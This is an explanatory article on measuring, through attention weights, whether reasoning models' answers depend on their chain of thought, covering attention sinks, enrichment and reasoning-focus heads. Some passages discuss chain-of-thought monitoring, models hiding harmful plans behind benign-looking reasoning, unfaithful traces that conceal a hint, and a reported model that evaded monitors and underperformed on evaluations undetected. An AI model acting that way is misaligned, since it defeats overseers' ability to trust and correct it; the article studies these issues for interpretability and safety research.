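# Attention-based checks on whether a language model reads its chain of thought

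## Deciding what the check is meant to show

Attention-based checks test whether a language model's answer draws on the reasoning the model wrote first. A language model is a program that continues a text one small unit at a time, and a reasoning model is one trained to write out its working at length before it answers. This working is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace, and special markers often separate it from the answer. Researchers record the numbers that the network computes while it produces the answer, and look in them for anything carried over from the reasoning.

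A correct derivation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical response correctly applies the Pythagorean theorem, gets 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to find a third side of 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. But the 5-12-13 triangle is common in textbooks, and a large model has very probably seen it many times in training. The model could have produced the same text whether it calculated 13 from the squares it had just written or retrieved 30 while processing the question and then wrote a derivation that reaches 30.

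Something like early retrieval seems to occur. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, the classifiers could often predict the final answer near the start of the chain of thought, well before a second model could find it in the text. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started much lower and rose as the reasoning went on. These results make the worry reasonable, but they don't show whether it applies to any single response. An answer that a classifier can predict may still be open to change, as the title of *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) suggests.

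### How information reaches the answer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one position in a sequence. At every position the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this vector the residual stream in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Researchers call all such intermediate numbers activations. The model's weights are the fixed numbers it learned in training, which are different from the attention weights defined below.

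Each layer has a feedforward part, which works on one position at a time, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. No other component does that second job, a fact that *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) relies on in taking apart a small transformer. The attention part consists of several attention heads working side by side. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at each available position to get a score. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output at position *i* is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

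$$
\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}
$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a query or key vector, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. If three positions are available and their scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Another learned matrix converts the weighted sum of the values into an update for the residual stream. The queries and keys thus determine how much position *i* draws from each position, while the values determine what information it receives.

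The condition *j* ≤ *i* means that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Answer tokens can therefore draw on both the question and the reasoning. Later parts of the reasoning can too, so the vector at a word like "therefore" may contain much more than the word, including a guess at the answer that the layers computed directly from the question. An answer token that attends to that position could pick up the guess.

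Within one pass, information only moves up through the model's layers. A result from a high layer gets back to the lowest layer only when the model writes a token and then processes it as new input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought. This is a good reason to expect a model to depend on its chain of thought for hard problems. The argument doesn't extend to the triangle problem, which the model may be able to answer from the question alone.

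After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To judge whether an internal change mattered, researchers compare the output before and after it, usually with one of two measures. The logit difference is the logit of one candidate answer minus that of a rival. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the whole probability distribution has moved. It is the logarithm of each token's old probability divided by its new one, averaged over all tokens using the old probabilities as weights.

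Suppose that "30" and "32" are the only plausible candidates for the perimeter, with logits of 4.2 and 2.0. The logit difference is 2.2, and the probabilities are about 0.90 and 0.10. A researcher disturbs the activations at the reasoning tokens, and the logits become 3.4 and 3.0. The logit difference falls to 0.4, the probabilities become about 0.60 and 0.40, and the KL divergence is about 0.23 (using natural logarithms). The most likely answer is still 30, so a count of changed answers would miss this shift. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) generally recommends the logit difference, because any effect that raises both logits equally cancels out. Unlike the logit difference, the KL divergence also reflects shifts towards tokens the researcher did not think to list.

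### Reading, dependence and faithfulness

"The answer uses the reasoning" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often gets passed off as evidence for another. The claims to keep apart are these:

- Reading: the answer tokens, meaning those the model generates after the reasoning ends, place attention on the reasoning tokens.
- Dependence: the answer would change if the reasoning, or its internal representation, were different.
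- Faithfulness: the reasoning, taken as ordinary English, correctly describes how the model produced the answer.

Saying that a model "reads" its chain of thought is a claim only about attention weights. On its own, the claim is almost trivial, because the softmax gives every available position a weight above zero. In any layer where the whole sequence is available, every answer token therefore reads every reasoning token at least slightly. The claim is informative only when it includes an amount of attention and something to compare it with.

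The triangle example shows how a model can read its reasoning without depending on it. Suppose the activations at the end of the question already strongly favour 30. When the model writes its final sentence, one attention head places most of its weight on the "30" at the end of the derivation and copies it, raising a logit that was already the highest. If the derivation were deleted, the model would still answer 30. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found substantial attention from answer to reasoning in three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs). They also ran separate interventions, because strong attention does not guarantee dependence.

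Dependence is always relative to a particular change. The model that answers 30 with the derivation deleted might well answer 32 if someone altered the last step to read "= 32 cm". It can do without the reasoning but follows it when it is present. A report of "dependence" is therefore not very informative unless it names the change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point about activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. A positive result there concerns the difference between the two chosen inputs. They also describe backup components, which take over part of a job when a researcher disables the component that normally does it. So even if the answer stays the same after an intervention, it may have come through the reasoning in the original run.

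*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of dependence without faithfulness, in a thought experiment. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can compute each one from those before it. The program in the thought experiment writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead. At each step it subtracts 10 from every number written so far, computes the next Catalan number, adds 10 and writes down the result. At the end it subtracts 10 from the last entry and reports 42. Changing one of the earlier numbers changes the answer, so the answer depends completely on the written numbers, even though a reader who takes them at face value is wrong about all of them.

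The gap matters even if trained models don't use a code like this. Barez and colleagues add the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle prompt. A model may copy 32 into its last step and then give 32 as its answer. The answer depends on that step, but the step presents the copied number as the result of addition. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied a related pattern in several families of models, in which a hint changes the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and the chain of thought justifies the new answer without mentioning the hint.

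Researchers disagree about how much a faithful text has to disclose. Barez and colleagues require the reasoning to be sound, causally relevant and complete, though it need not list every internal operation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that tests built on hints overstate unfaithfulness. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether leaving out a cause is as bad as giving a false one, and anyone testing for faithfulness should decide that before looking at the results.

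The stronger claims do not always imply the weaker ones either. A model might write "this is the 5-12-13 triangle, so the perimeter is 30", and that could accurately describe a retrieval that would have happened anyway. The description would then be faithful even though nothing depends on it. Barez and colleagues would still call it unfaithful, since they count causal relevance as part of faithfulness. An answer can also depend on a step that the answer's tokens barely attend to, if a position after that step has picked up the result and passes it on.

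The Alignment Forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives the example of converting the hexadecimal number 66666 to decimal. A model is unlikely to have the result reliably stored, so it plausibly works through the conversion, writes down 419,430, and refers back to that figure later. Problems of this kind are useful positive controls, because a check that finds no dependence on the chain of thought here is probably faulty.

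### Who needs which claim

The distinction matters most to people who monitor models for misbehaviour. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads another model's reasoning and flags signs of harmful intent. The reasoning does not have to describe the whole computation for the monitor to work, but it must include the dangerous part in words the monitor can understand. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring might work. On hard tasks a model may need to write its reasoning down, and on easier ones it may tend to do so anyway. Only the first reason implies that the model depends on the text. A model that merely tends to write its reasoning down could plan something harmful in its activations and leave a harmless-looking text. The research they call for includes comparing the tokens that a monitor treats as important with those that stand out under white-box methods,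 which examine a model's internals. Attention-based checks are one way to make that comparison.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and most of the evidence comes from tests that asked for evasion. Still, the company concluded that auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought are important. These findings don't measure whether Astra's answers depend on its reasoning, and a text monitor alone cannot determine that.

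Someone debugging an error can start with much less evidence. Zhang and colleagues examined an algebra problem whose correct answer was 6*r*² − 4*r* − 24. One of their models dropped the −24 after asserting in its reasoning, without visible justification, that "C is 0". Averaged over all heads, attention from that assertion fell mostly on nearby words, but one head in layer 16 gave about five times the average weight to an earlier remark that the *r*³ term was zero and could be ignored. The model probably confused the missing cubic term with the constant. The attention pattern is evidence only about whether the model read the remark, not about whether it caused the error, since the paper's interventions use a different task. A debugger can test this by editing the remark and running the model again.

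Many researchers treat the chain of thought as an explanation. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers built around chain of thought present it as a way of making models interpretable. These researchers need to show that the chain of thought is faithful, which is the hardest of the claims to establish. Internal checks can refute faithfulness more easily than they can confirm it. If the answer stays the same under every reasonable change to the steps, the steps are a poor account of why the model gave it. If the answer does change, the words may still mislead, as the Catalan program illustrates.

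All of these checks require access to the model's weights and activations, and the interventions also require a way to change activations during a run. An interface that returns only text provides neither, and outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning from many commercial models. Outside researchers can then test only the text, while the developer can still examine the model's internals. Published work on attention therefore relies mostly on models with public weights, often small ones. Zhang and colleagues chose theirs partly for their size and accessible reasoning traces, and they caution that the findings may not apply to the full DeepSeek-R1 or to OpenAI's o1.

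## Measuring how much attention the answer pays to the reasoning

A researcher who has the model's weights can measure the attention from an answer to the reasoning in a few steps. The researcher divides a finished transcript into the first token, the question with any instructions, the reasoning, the markers around the reasoning, and the answer. They then run the transcript through the model again, keep the attention weights of the answer tokens, and average them over tokens, heads and layers. The result depends heavily on which attention weights they average and what they compare the average with.

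### Recording the answer's attention

The second run processes the whole transcript in one pass. The model originally generated the tokens one at a time, but the attention weights are the same apart from rounding, because no position can attend to a later one. The second run must use exactly the original tokens. Some chat templates, which convert a conversation into the model's input format, delete the reasoning from earlier replies, leaving no chain of thought to measure.

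A rerun is often necessary because the fast attention routines in ordinary software never store the weights. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed models a series of letters and asked which of two had appeared more often. Where their software did not return the weights, they reran the text with eager attention, a slower routine that does. They recorded only layers with full attention, five in each of four small models. Many recent models also have layers in which a position can attend only to a short stretch of preceding text. Including those layers would lower the average attention to distant reasoning because of the architecture alone.

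Memory is the main practical obstacle. Each head produces a table of weights, with one row for every attending position and one column for every position it can attend to. For a transcript of 4,000 tokens and a model with 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), the full tables at 2 bytes a weight need 4,000 × 4,000 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 33 GB. If the answer has 100 tokens, its rows need only about 0.8 GB. The researcher can avoid storing the full tables by processing the question and reasoning with the fast routine, keeping their keys and values, and switching to the slow routine for the answer tokens. Someone who needs only segment totals can sum each row by segment as the model computes it and store about a megabyte.

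The choice of rows also matters. A model predicts each token from the position before it, so the attention behind the answer's first token is in the row for the last position before the answer, often the closing marker. Xue and colleagues used a single row of this kind because their models answered with one letter. Zhang and colleagues averaged over all the answer tokens. Reasoning models often restate the solution at length in their answers before giving the result, so such an average mostly reflects how the model wrote the explanation. In the triangle problem, the row just before the "30" is more useful for finding out where that number came from.

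### Reading share and enrichment

The reading share is the fraction of the answer tokens' attention that falls on the reasoning. The same calculation works for any segment *S*. With *A* as the set of answer positions and *N* as the total number of heads in all layers, the share of *S* is

$$
r_S=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{h=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in S}a^{(h)}_{ij}
$$

Each row of weights adds up to 1, so the shares of all the segments do too.

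A long segment can collect a large share just by being long. Enrichment corrects for this by dividing a segment's share of attention by its share of the available tokens:

$$
e_S=\frac{r_S}{n_S/n}
$$

Here $n_S$ is the number of tokens in the segment and $n$ is the number in all segments together. A segment would have an enrichment of 1 if the heads spread their attention evenly.

An invented transcript has a first token followed by 200 question tokens, 3,000 reasoning tokens and 100 answer tokens, not counting the markers. The answer's attention is split among these segments as 0.40, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.15, respectively. The last two columns exclude the first token and rescale the remaining attention to sum to 1.

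| Segment | Tokens | Share of attention | Share without first token | Enrichment without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Question | 200 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 2.75 |
| Reasoning | 3,000 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Answer | 100 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 8.25 |

The reasoning has 58% of the remaining attention but 91% of the remaining tokens, an enrichment of 0.64. The question has 17% of the attention and 6% of the tokens, an enrichment of 2.75. The reasoning ranks first by share of attention but last by enrichment, while the answer moves from second to first and the question from third to second. A paper could therefore use the same weights to report either that the answer attends mainly to the reasoning or that it attends to the reasoning less than expected by chance.

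(The 8.25 is too low, strictly speaking. The first answer token can attend to only one answer token, itself, and the last can attend to all 100. Counting about 50 available answer tokens on average raises the answer's enrichment to about 16 and barely changes the others.)

The share is the better measure of how much of the heads' total attention goes to the reasoning. Enrichment is better for comparing transcripts of different lengths, and the two can move in opposite directions. In another experiment by Xue and colleagues, models played ten rounds of the counting game in one conversation, without writing any reasoning. When the models answered, the current round's letters received 4.45% of the attention in rounds 1 to 3 and 3.79% in rounds 8 to 10. By then the conversation was several times longer, so the letters' enrichment must have risen. The models were giving each letter more attention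 relative to the rest of the text, even though the share alone would suggest that they had begun to neglect the letters.

The answer can attend strongly to part of the reasoning even when enrichment for the reasoning as a whole is low. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 reasoning tokens contain the last calculation and receive 0.25 of the 0.35 of attention that goes to the reasoning. Enrichment is then about 46 for those 30 tokens and about 0.19 for the other 2,970. Most of a long chain of thought may be of no use to the answer, and averaging over the whole segment hides the part that is useful.

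Segments also divide the text by position, which is only a rough guide to where information came from. Reasoning models, for example, often begin by restating the question. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) studied these restatements in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on grade-school word problems, measuring attention from the first 32 tokens of what the paper treats as the answer. These tokens attended more to the restatement when the model got the problem right, and more to the original question when it got the problem wrong. A researcher who labels the restatement as reasoning will count attention to a copy of the question as attention to the model's working.

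In their close study of individual transcripts, Xue and colleagues avoided this by labelling letters the model had copied from the input separately from the counts and conclusions it had written itself. In the transcripts they show, some of the model's attention went to these counts and conclusions when it answered. They chose these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is, though most of the others they inspected looked similar.

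### Attention sinks

The first token in the example takes 40% of the attention, and it would do so whatever the transcript was about. It is an attention sink, a position that collects a lot of attention while carrying little information. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens. Its key vector is also small, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the attention score is still high. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when it has nothing useful to fetch. Putting most of that weight on a position with a tiny value vector lets the head add almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this helps the model by preventing information from different positions from mixing too much.

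The usual correction is to drop the first token and rescale the other shares. In a single transcript, this multiplies every remaining share by the same factor (1/0.60 in the example), so their order doesn't change. The correction matters more when comparing models or heads, because some put far more weight on the first token than others.

The reading share depends on whether the researcher averages over heads before or after rescaling the weights to exclude the first token. In a model with two heads, one might give 0.98 to the first token, 0.018 to the reasoning and 0.002 to the question, while the other gives them 0.10, 0.27 and 0.63. Rescaling each head and then averaging gives a reading share of 0.60, while averaging first and then rescaling gives 0.31. Rescaling first counts both heads equally, even though the first head puts only 0.02 of its attention on the reasoning and question combined.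 Xue and colleagues averaged the raw weights over heads before rescaling, which is the safer default.

Dropping one token is not always enough. According to *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), idle heads in Llama 2 7B and OLMo use both the first token and the first delimiter, such as a full stop, as sinks. Those in Llama 3.1 8B use only the first token, at least on ordinary prose. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), Wong, Zhang and colleagues found another kind of sink inside reasoning traces. These secondary sinks behave like ordinary tokens in the early layers and become sinks in the middle of the network. They can appear anywhere in the text, and in one 14-billion-parameter model they lasted for between 2 and 22 layers.

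This affects the three models that Zhang and colleagues studied. Wong and colleagues ran 30 reasoning traces on competition problems through a large set of models, including those three. R1-Llama-8B had one ordinary sink per trace and no secondary ones. R1-Qwen-1.5B had two ordinary sinks per trace. R1-Qwen-7B also had two, plus 1,284 secondary sinks, or about 43 per trace. A second set of 500 traces gave about 12 per trace. The additional ordinary sink in the two Qwen models is probably part of the chat format, where it would inflate the question's share of attention. The secondary sinks inflate the reasoning's share.

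Researchers can easily mistake attention to secondary sinks for evidence that the model is reading its reasoning. Wong and colleagues describe these sinks as mostly uninformative tokens, but in the 14-billion-parameter model 18% of them were the token "1". In a mathematical derivation, strong attention to a "1" looks just like the model using that number. Researchers can screen for sinks by comparing each residual-stream vector with the first token's vector in the same layer. Wong and colleagues classed a position as a sink if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, exceeded 0.95.

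A more general correction takes account of what each position contributes. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector that it scales, after the head's output matrix has transformed that vector:

$$
c_{ij}=a_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j\rVert
$$

Suppose this length is 1 everywhere except at sinks, where it is 0.05, and that 0.10 of the reasoning's 0.35 goes to secondary sinks. The first token then contributes 0.02, the question 0.10, the reasoning 0.255 and the answer 0.15. The reasoning supplies 49% of the total, compared with 58% when the researcher only drops the first token. Value-weighting handles sinks that nobody has identified, and it requires only one extra number for each head and position. But it ignores direction, so it misses that two long vectors can cancel each other out and that a short one can matter a lot if later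 layers respond to it.

### Attention in three distilled models

Zhang and colleagues carried out the most detailed analysis of attention from answers to reasoning in the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models: R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-1.5B. They used 100 responses per model from each of two datasets, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and WildBench (requests from real users). The responses came from an earlier comparison in which they had discarded any that ran past 10,000 tokens or had the wrong format, so the sample leaves out the longest chains of thought. R1-Llama-8B finished only 412 of the 500 MATH-500 problems at the first attempt.

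In all three models, a substantial share of the answer's attention went to the reasoning, but a larger share went to the answer's own tokens. The first token received a noticeable share, the question relatively little, and the markers around the reasoning almost none. Zhang and colleagues present the shares as box plots without listing exact values. The pattern on WildBench was similar, but the reasoning's share varied more, probably because the requests were more diverse.

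These are raw shares, which makes the low figure for the question hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it is low because the question is further from the answer and because MATH-500 questions are short. Enrichment corrects for length. In the invented example, the question has the smallest share of any segment, yet each of its tokens gets more than four times as much attention as the average reasoning token. The raw shares show that the answers attend to the reasoning a good deal, but not whether they attend to it more than to the question once length is accounted for.

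The result for the markers has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues infer that the markers mainly separate the segments and do not store or summarise what came before. But each marker is only about one token long, and a single token that received 1% of the attention in a 3,301-token transcript would have an enrichment of 33. In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at attention from the closing marker to earlier text, using a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and part of MATH-500. The marker often attended to sentences that opened the reasoning or stated key conclusions.

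These findings are consistent, because a marker can gather information from the reasoning even if later answer tokens rarely attend to it. The model predicts the first answer token at the marker or just after it, so that information is already available for the prediction. An average over a few hundred answer tokens would barely show this effect.

Choi and colleagues also corrected for length by scoring each reasoning step by its average attention per token. They deleted the lowest-scoring steps from the model's memory while it was still reasoning. For the Qwen model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 63.4%, so low attention per token was at least a usable guide to text the model did not need.

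### Reasoning-focus heads

Averaging over a thousand heads obscures what each one does, so Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads in each model by how strongly they attended from the answer to the reasoning. The top ten were mostly in the middle layers: 8 to 16 in R1-Llama-8B, 14 to 22 in R1-Qwen-7B and 12 to 20 in R1-Qwen-1.5B. They called these reasoning-focus heads, and their later patching experiment pointed to roughly the same layers.

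The researchers also checked whether the new heads were a known type. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Retrieval heads copy relevant passages from a long text. The new heads overlapped very little with the top ten of either type, which makes it less likely that they are just copying. But the test for induction heads used short strings such as "one two three one two three", so a head could do poorly on it and still copy from a long derivation.

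Zhang and colleagues noticed a serious flaw in ranking heads by raw share. Some heads in the earliest layers, including head 22 in layer 0 of R1-Llama-8B, also scored highly, but they spread their attention almost evenly over earlier text, such as punctuation and prepositions. In the invented transcript, a perfectly even head would give 91% of its attention to the reasoning without selecting anything, far more than the overall average of 35%. *FROST* (2026) describes a similar contrast in Phi-4-Reasoning on one example problem, where attention was fairly uniform in the shallow layers and concentrated on particular tokens in deeper ones.

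Enrichment identifies these heads because an even head scores about 1 on every segment. Another approach is to test whether a head distinguishes between parts of the reasoning. *ATTNPO* (2026) used three language models to label reasoning steps as essential or redundant, and kept only the steps on which all three agreed. It then compared how much attention each head gave to the two groups while the model wrote its final answer. An even head has no advantage in this comparison unless the essential steps tend to be longer.

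In R1-Qwen-7B, secondary sinks may also affect the measurements. Most appear in layer 11 and some may persist for many layers, so they could still be attracting attention in layers 14 to 22. Zhang and colleagues did not remove these sinks, which Wong and colleagues described only later. The middle-layer result probably doesn't depend on them, because R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-1.5B show it too and have no secondary sinks. But removing them could change the ranking of individual heads in R1-Qwen-7B.

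The main evidence that these heads are "reasoning-focused" is the shape of their attention. Zhang and colleagues selected one head from each model and plotted its attention weights on sample problems. Most plots had a diagonal band in the region where answer tokens attend to reasoning tokens, which means that the start of the answer attended to the start of the reasoning and attention moved forward as the answer went on. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) reports the same forward drift using the average position of attention. The early-layer heads did not show this band.

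Many of the bands ended near words like "wait" or "alternatively", which these models often use to begin a check or a second attempt. But some bands continued past the first "wait" when the model was re-examining a step in the middle of a solution, and bands also appeared in traces without any such words. Some plots had several parallel bands, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the head following more than one solution.

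A diagonal band is good evidence that a head matches parts of the answer to parts of the reasoning, but weaker evidence of how the model uses the match. These answers usually repeat the derivation in its original order, so a head that helps the model rephrase each sentence would produce a diagonal whether or not the final result came from the derivation.

### What one head adds to an error report

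When R1-Qwen-1.5B mistakenly asserted "C is 0" while simplifying 4(3*r*³ + 5*r* − 6) − 6(2*r*³ − *r*² + 4*r*), a single head, head 2 in layer 16, linked the assertion to the remark about the *r*³ term. Zhang and colleagues used the rows of the reasoning tokens because the mistake occurred before the answer began. The same method can trace any later text to an earlier source.

The head also attended to "−24", the correct constant, which the model had worked out earlier in the trace, so the right value was available when the model wrote "C is 0". Zhang and colleagues suspect that the feedforward part of the layer mishandled the information the head retrieved. Their explanation is plausible, but the attention plot would have looked just as reasonable if the model had written "C is −24". The weights still narrow the search to two earlier passages.

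Researchers who pick out heads this way should select them on one set of transcripts and report results on another. With about a thousand heads to choose from, some will score highly by luck on the transcripts used to select them. Xue and colleagues used half of their trials to find the smallest set of heads that carried at least 90% of the attention to the letters, then measured those heads in the other half. In the ten-round experiment, this left 15 heads in each Qwen model and 17 in each Gemma model.

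Zhang and colleagues did not split their data, but eight of the top ten heads on WildBench were also in the top ten on MATH-500, so their high rankings are unlikely to be due to luck. The overlap doesn't rule out length bias, because a head that spreads its attention evenly will do so on both datasets.

### Comparing with another trace

Enrichment compares the measured attention with an even spread, but attention heads attend more to recent text, line breaks and numbers, whatever the text is about. For a better baseline, the researcher can replace the reasoning with an equally long trace from an unrelated problem, keep the question and answer fixed, and measure the attention again.

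If the reading share without the first token is 0.58 for the original trace and 0.52 for the unrelated one, only 0.06 of the 0.58 depends on the content. The rest reflects the presence of 3,000 tokens of reasoning-like text between the question and the answer. Calculating this difference separately for each head is useful because an average over heads can hide a few with large differences.

One drawback of the replacement is that it makes the transcript unnatural. A model would rarely write a perimeter of 30 cm after a page about train timetables, so its attention heads may put more weight on the first token or the question. Reporting every segment's raw share of attention alongside the difference makes such shifts visible.

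Shuffling the sentences of the original trace is a milder change that keeps the vocabulary, length and topic but removes the order of the argument. How much the order matters depends on the model. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, shuffled reasoning sentences and looked only at the final answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, their measure of sensitivity to order was 84% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.5% for GPT-5.4. For a model like GPT-5.4, a shuffled trace may be nearly as useful as the original, so similar attention to both would not be surprising.

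The shuffled trace still contains the result, and a head that attends to "30 cm" can do so in the middle of the text as easily as at the end. If the original and shuffled traces receive the same attention, the head's attention may not depend on content, or the head may be attending to the same number in a new place. The unrelated trace can distinguish these possibilities, as long as it doesn't also contain the number.

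## Finding which steps the answer reads and in what order

A reading share of 0.58 could come from an answer that follows the derivation line by line, or from one that attends almost entirely to the derivation's last sentence. Telling these apart requires looking at where in the reasoning the attention falls. In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues tracked how attention moved from one answer token to the next. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that receive attention from much of the later text, though nearly all of that text is more reasoning rather than the answer.

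### The attention centroid

Chen and colleagues take the attention that one answer token gives to the reasoning, rescale it to add up to 1, and calculate its average position. They call this the attention centroid. For answer token *i* and a chain of thought of *T* tokens, it is

$$
y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{j}{T}\,\tilde a_{ij},\qquad \tilde a_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}a_{ik}}
$$

Suppose the reasoning has four tokens, at positions 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and an answer token gives them weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The centroid is 0.025 + 0.1 + 0.225 + 0.4 = 0.75, or three quarters of the way through the reasoning.

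Two scores compare the centroids with progress through the answer. With *A* answer tokens and $x_i=i/A$, they are

$$
\text{correlation score}=\operatorname{corr}(x,y),\qquad \text{diagonal score}=1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}(y_i-x_i)^2}
$$

The correlation score is high when later answer tokens attend to later reasoning, even if the centroid moves little. The diagonal score is high when the centroid is about as far through the reasoning as the answer token is through the answer. An answer of four tokens with centroids of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 has a correlation score of 1 but a diagonal score of 0.78.

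A diagonal score of 0.78 is only slightly higher than the score of about 0.71 that a long answer gets by spreading its attention evenly over the reasoning, which puts every centroid near 0.5. The centroid can also be misleading because it is an average. A token that gives half its attention to position 0.1 and half to 0.9 has a centroid of 0.5, a position it doesn't attend to. And because of the rescaling, an answer that gives the reasoning 1% of its attention can score as well as one that gives it 60%, so the scores need to be reported with the reading share.

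A forward drift doesn't have to follow the content either, because a head could attend further along the reasoning as the answer gets longer. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning would distinguish heads that follow content from heads that follow position. Suppose an answer restates four steps, A, B, C and D, in order, and a researcher rearranges them in the reasoning as C, A, D, B. A head that follows the content now has centroids of 0.5, 1, 0.25 and 0.75, and its correlation score falls from 1 to 0. A head that follows position still scores 1.

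Basu and Chakraborty used shuffling to test the amount of attention, but not its order. On four of five tasks, their attention measure for DeepSeek-R1 was 7 to 19 percentage points higher with the original order than with a shuffled one. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the order made no difference to the measure on grade-school mathematics, yet they report that deleting a single step changed the model's answer 55% of the time. The sample was small (N = 50), but the result suggests that a model can depend on its reasoning even if shuffling the sentences doesn't change its measured attention.

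Chen and colleagues also score what the answer attends to. They have language models such as GPT-5 label parts of each trace as good (problem constraints, correct intermediate steps) or bad (wrong calculations, misleading branches), and mark key answer tokens such as the final number. A solution gets high semantic scores if its most-attended reasoning tokens are mostly good and its key answer tokens attend to good parts. It also does well if the first and last 5% of the reasoning each get about 8% of the attention. They average the order scores and the semantic scores separately, then add the two averages to get a self-reading quality (SRQ) score. Since the labels depend on whether the steps are correct, a trace full of mistakes will tend to have a low SRQ score however the model reads it.

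### Orderly reading and correct answers

In correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the centroid usually moved forward through the reasoning while the answer's attention kept returning to constraints, plans and conclusions. Chen and colleagues call this pattern benign self-reading and interpret it as a sign of the model's certainty. Three people then looked for the pattern in 200 randomly chosen solutions from R1-Llama-8B, and in a separate set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The table leaves out three solutions from the random sample that they disagreed on.

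| Sample | Answer | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Correct | 159 | 12 |
| Random | Incorrect | 3 | 23 |
| Balanced | Correct | 48 | 2 |
| Balanced | Incorrect | 4 | 46 |

In the random sample, 93% of the correct solutions and 12% of the incorrect ones had the pattern. In the balanced set, the figures were 96% and 8%. The association is strong, but the paper doesn't mention hiding from the annotators which answers were correct. If they knew, they may have been more willing to see order in the correct solutions.

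But an answer's correctness doesn't show whether it depends on the chain of thought. A model that retrieves the triangle's perimeter and then restates a tidy derivation can also show the pattern. The pattern may be missing when a model follows a muddled derivation to a wrong answer, even though that answer depends completely on what the model wrote.

Problem difficulty could explain much of the association. Harder problems lead to longer traces with more false starts, and also to more wrong answers. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the competition problems of MATH-500, using only correct solutions, the diagonal band was broader and less regular than on GSM8K. A messy trace thus seems to affect the attention pattern even when the answer is right. A fairer comparison would use correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, with traces of similar length.

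Descriptions of failed reasoning also vary. Chen and colleagues found scattered attention in incorrect solutions, while Choi and colleagues compared one failed trace with one successful trace and found very sparse attention in the failed one. The plots from Choi and colleagues show attention within the reasoning, and two traces are too few to settle anything, but "disorderly" attention evidently takes more than one form.

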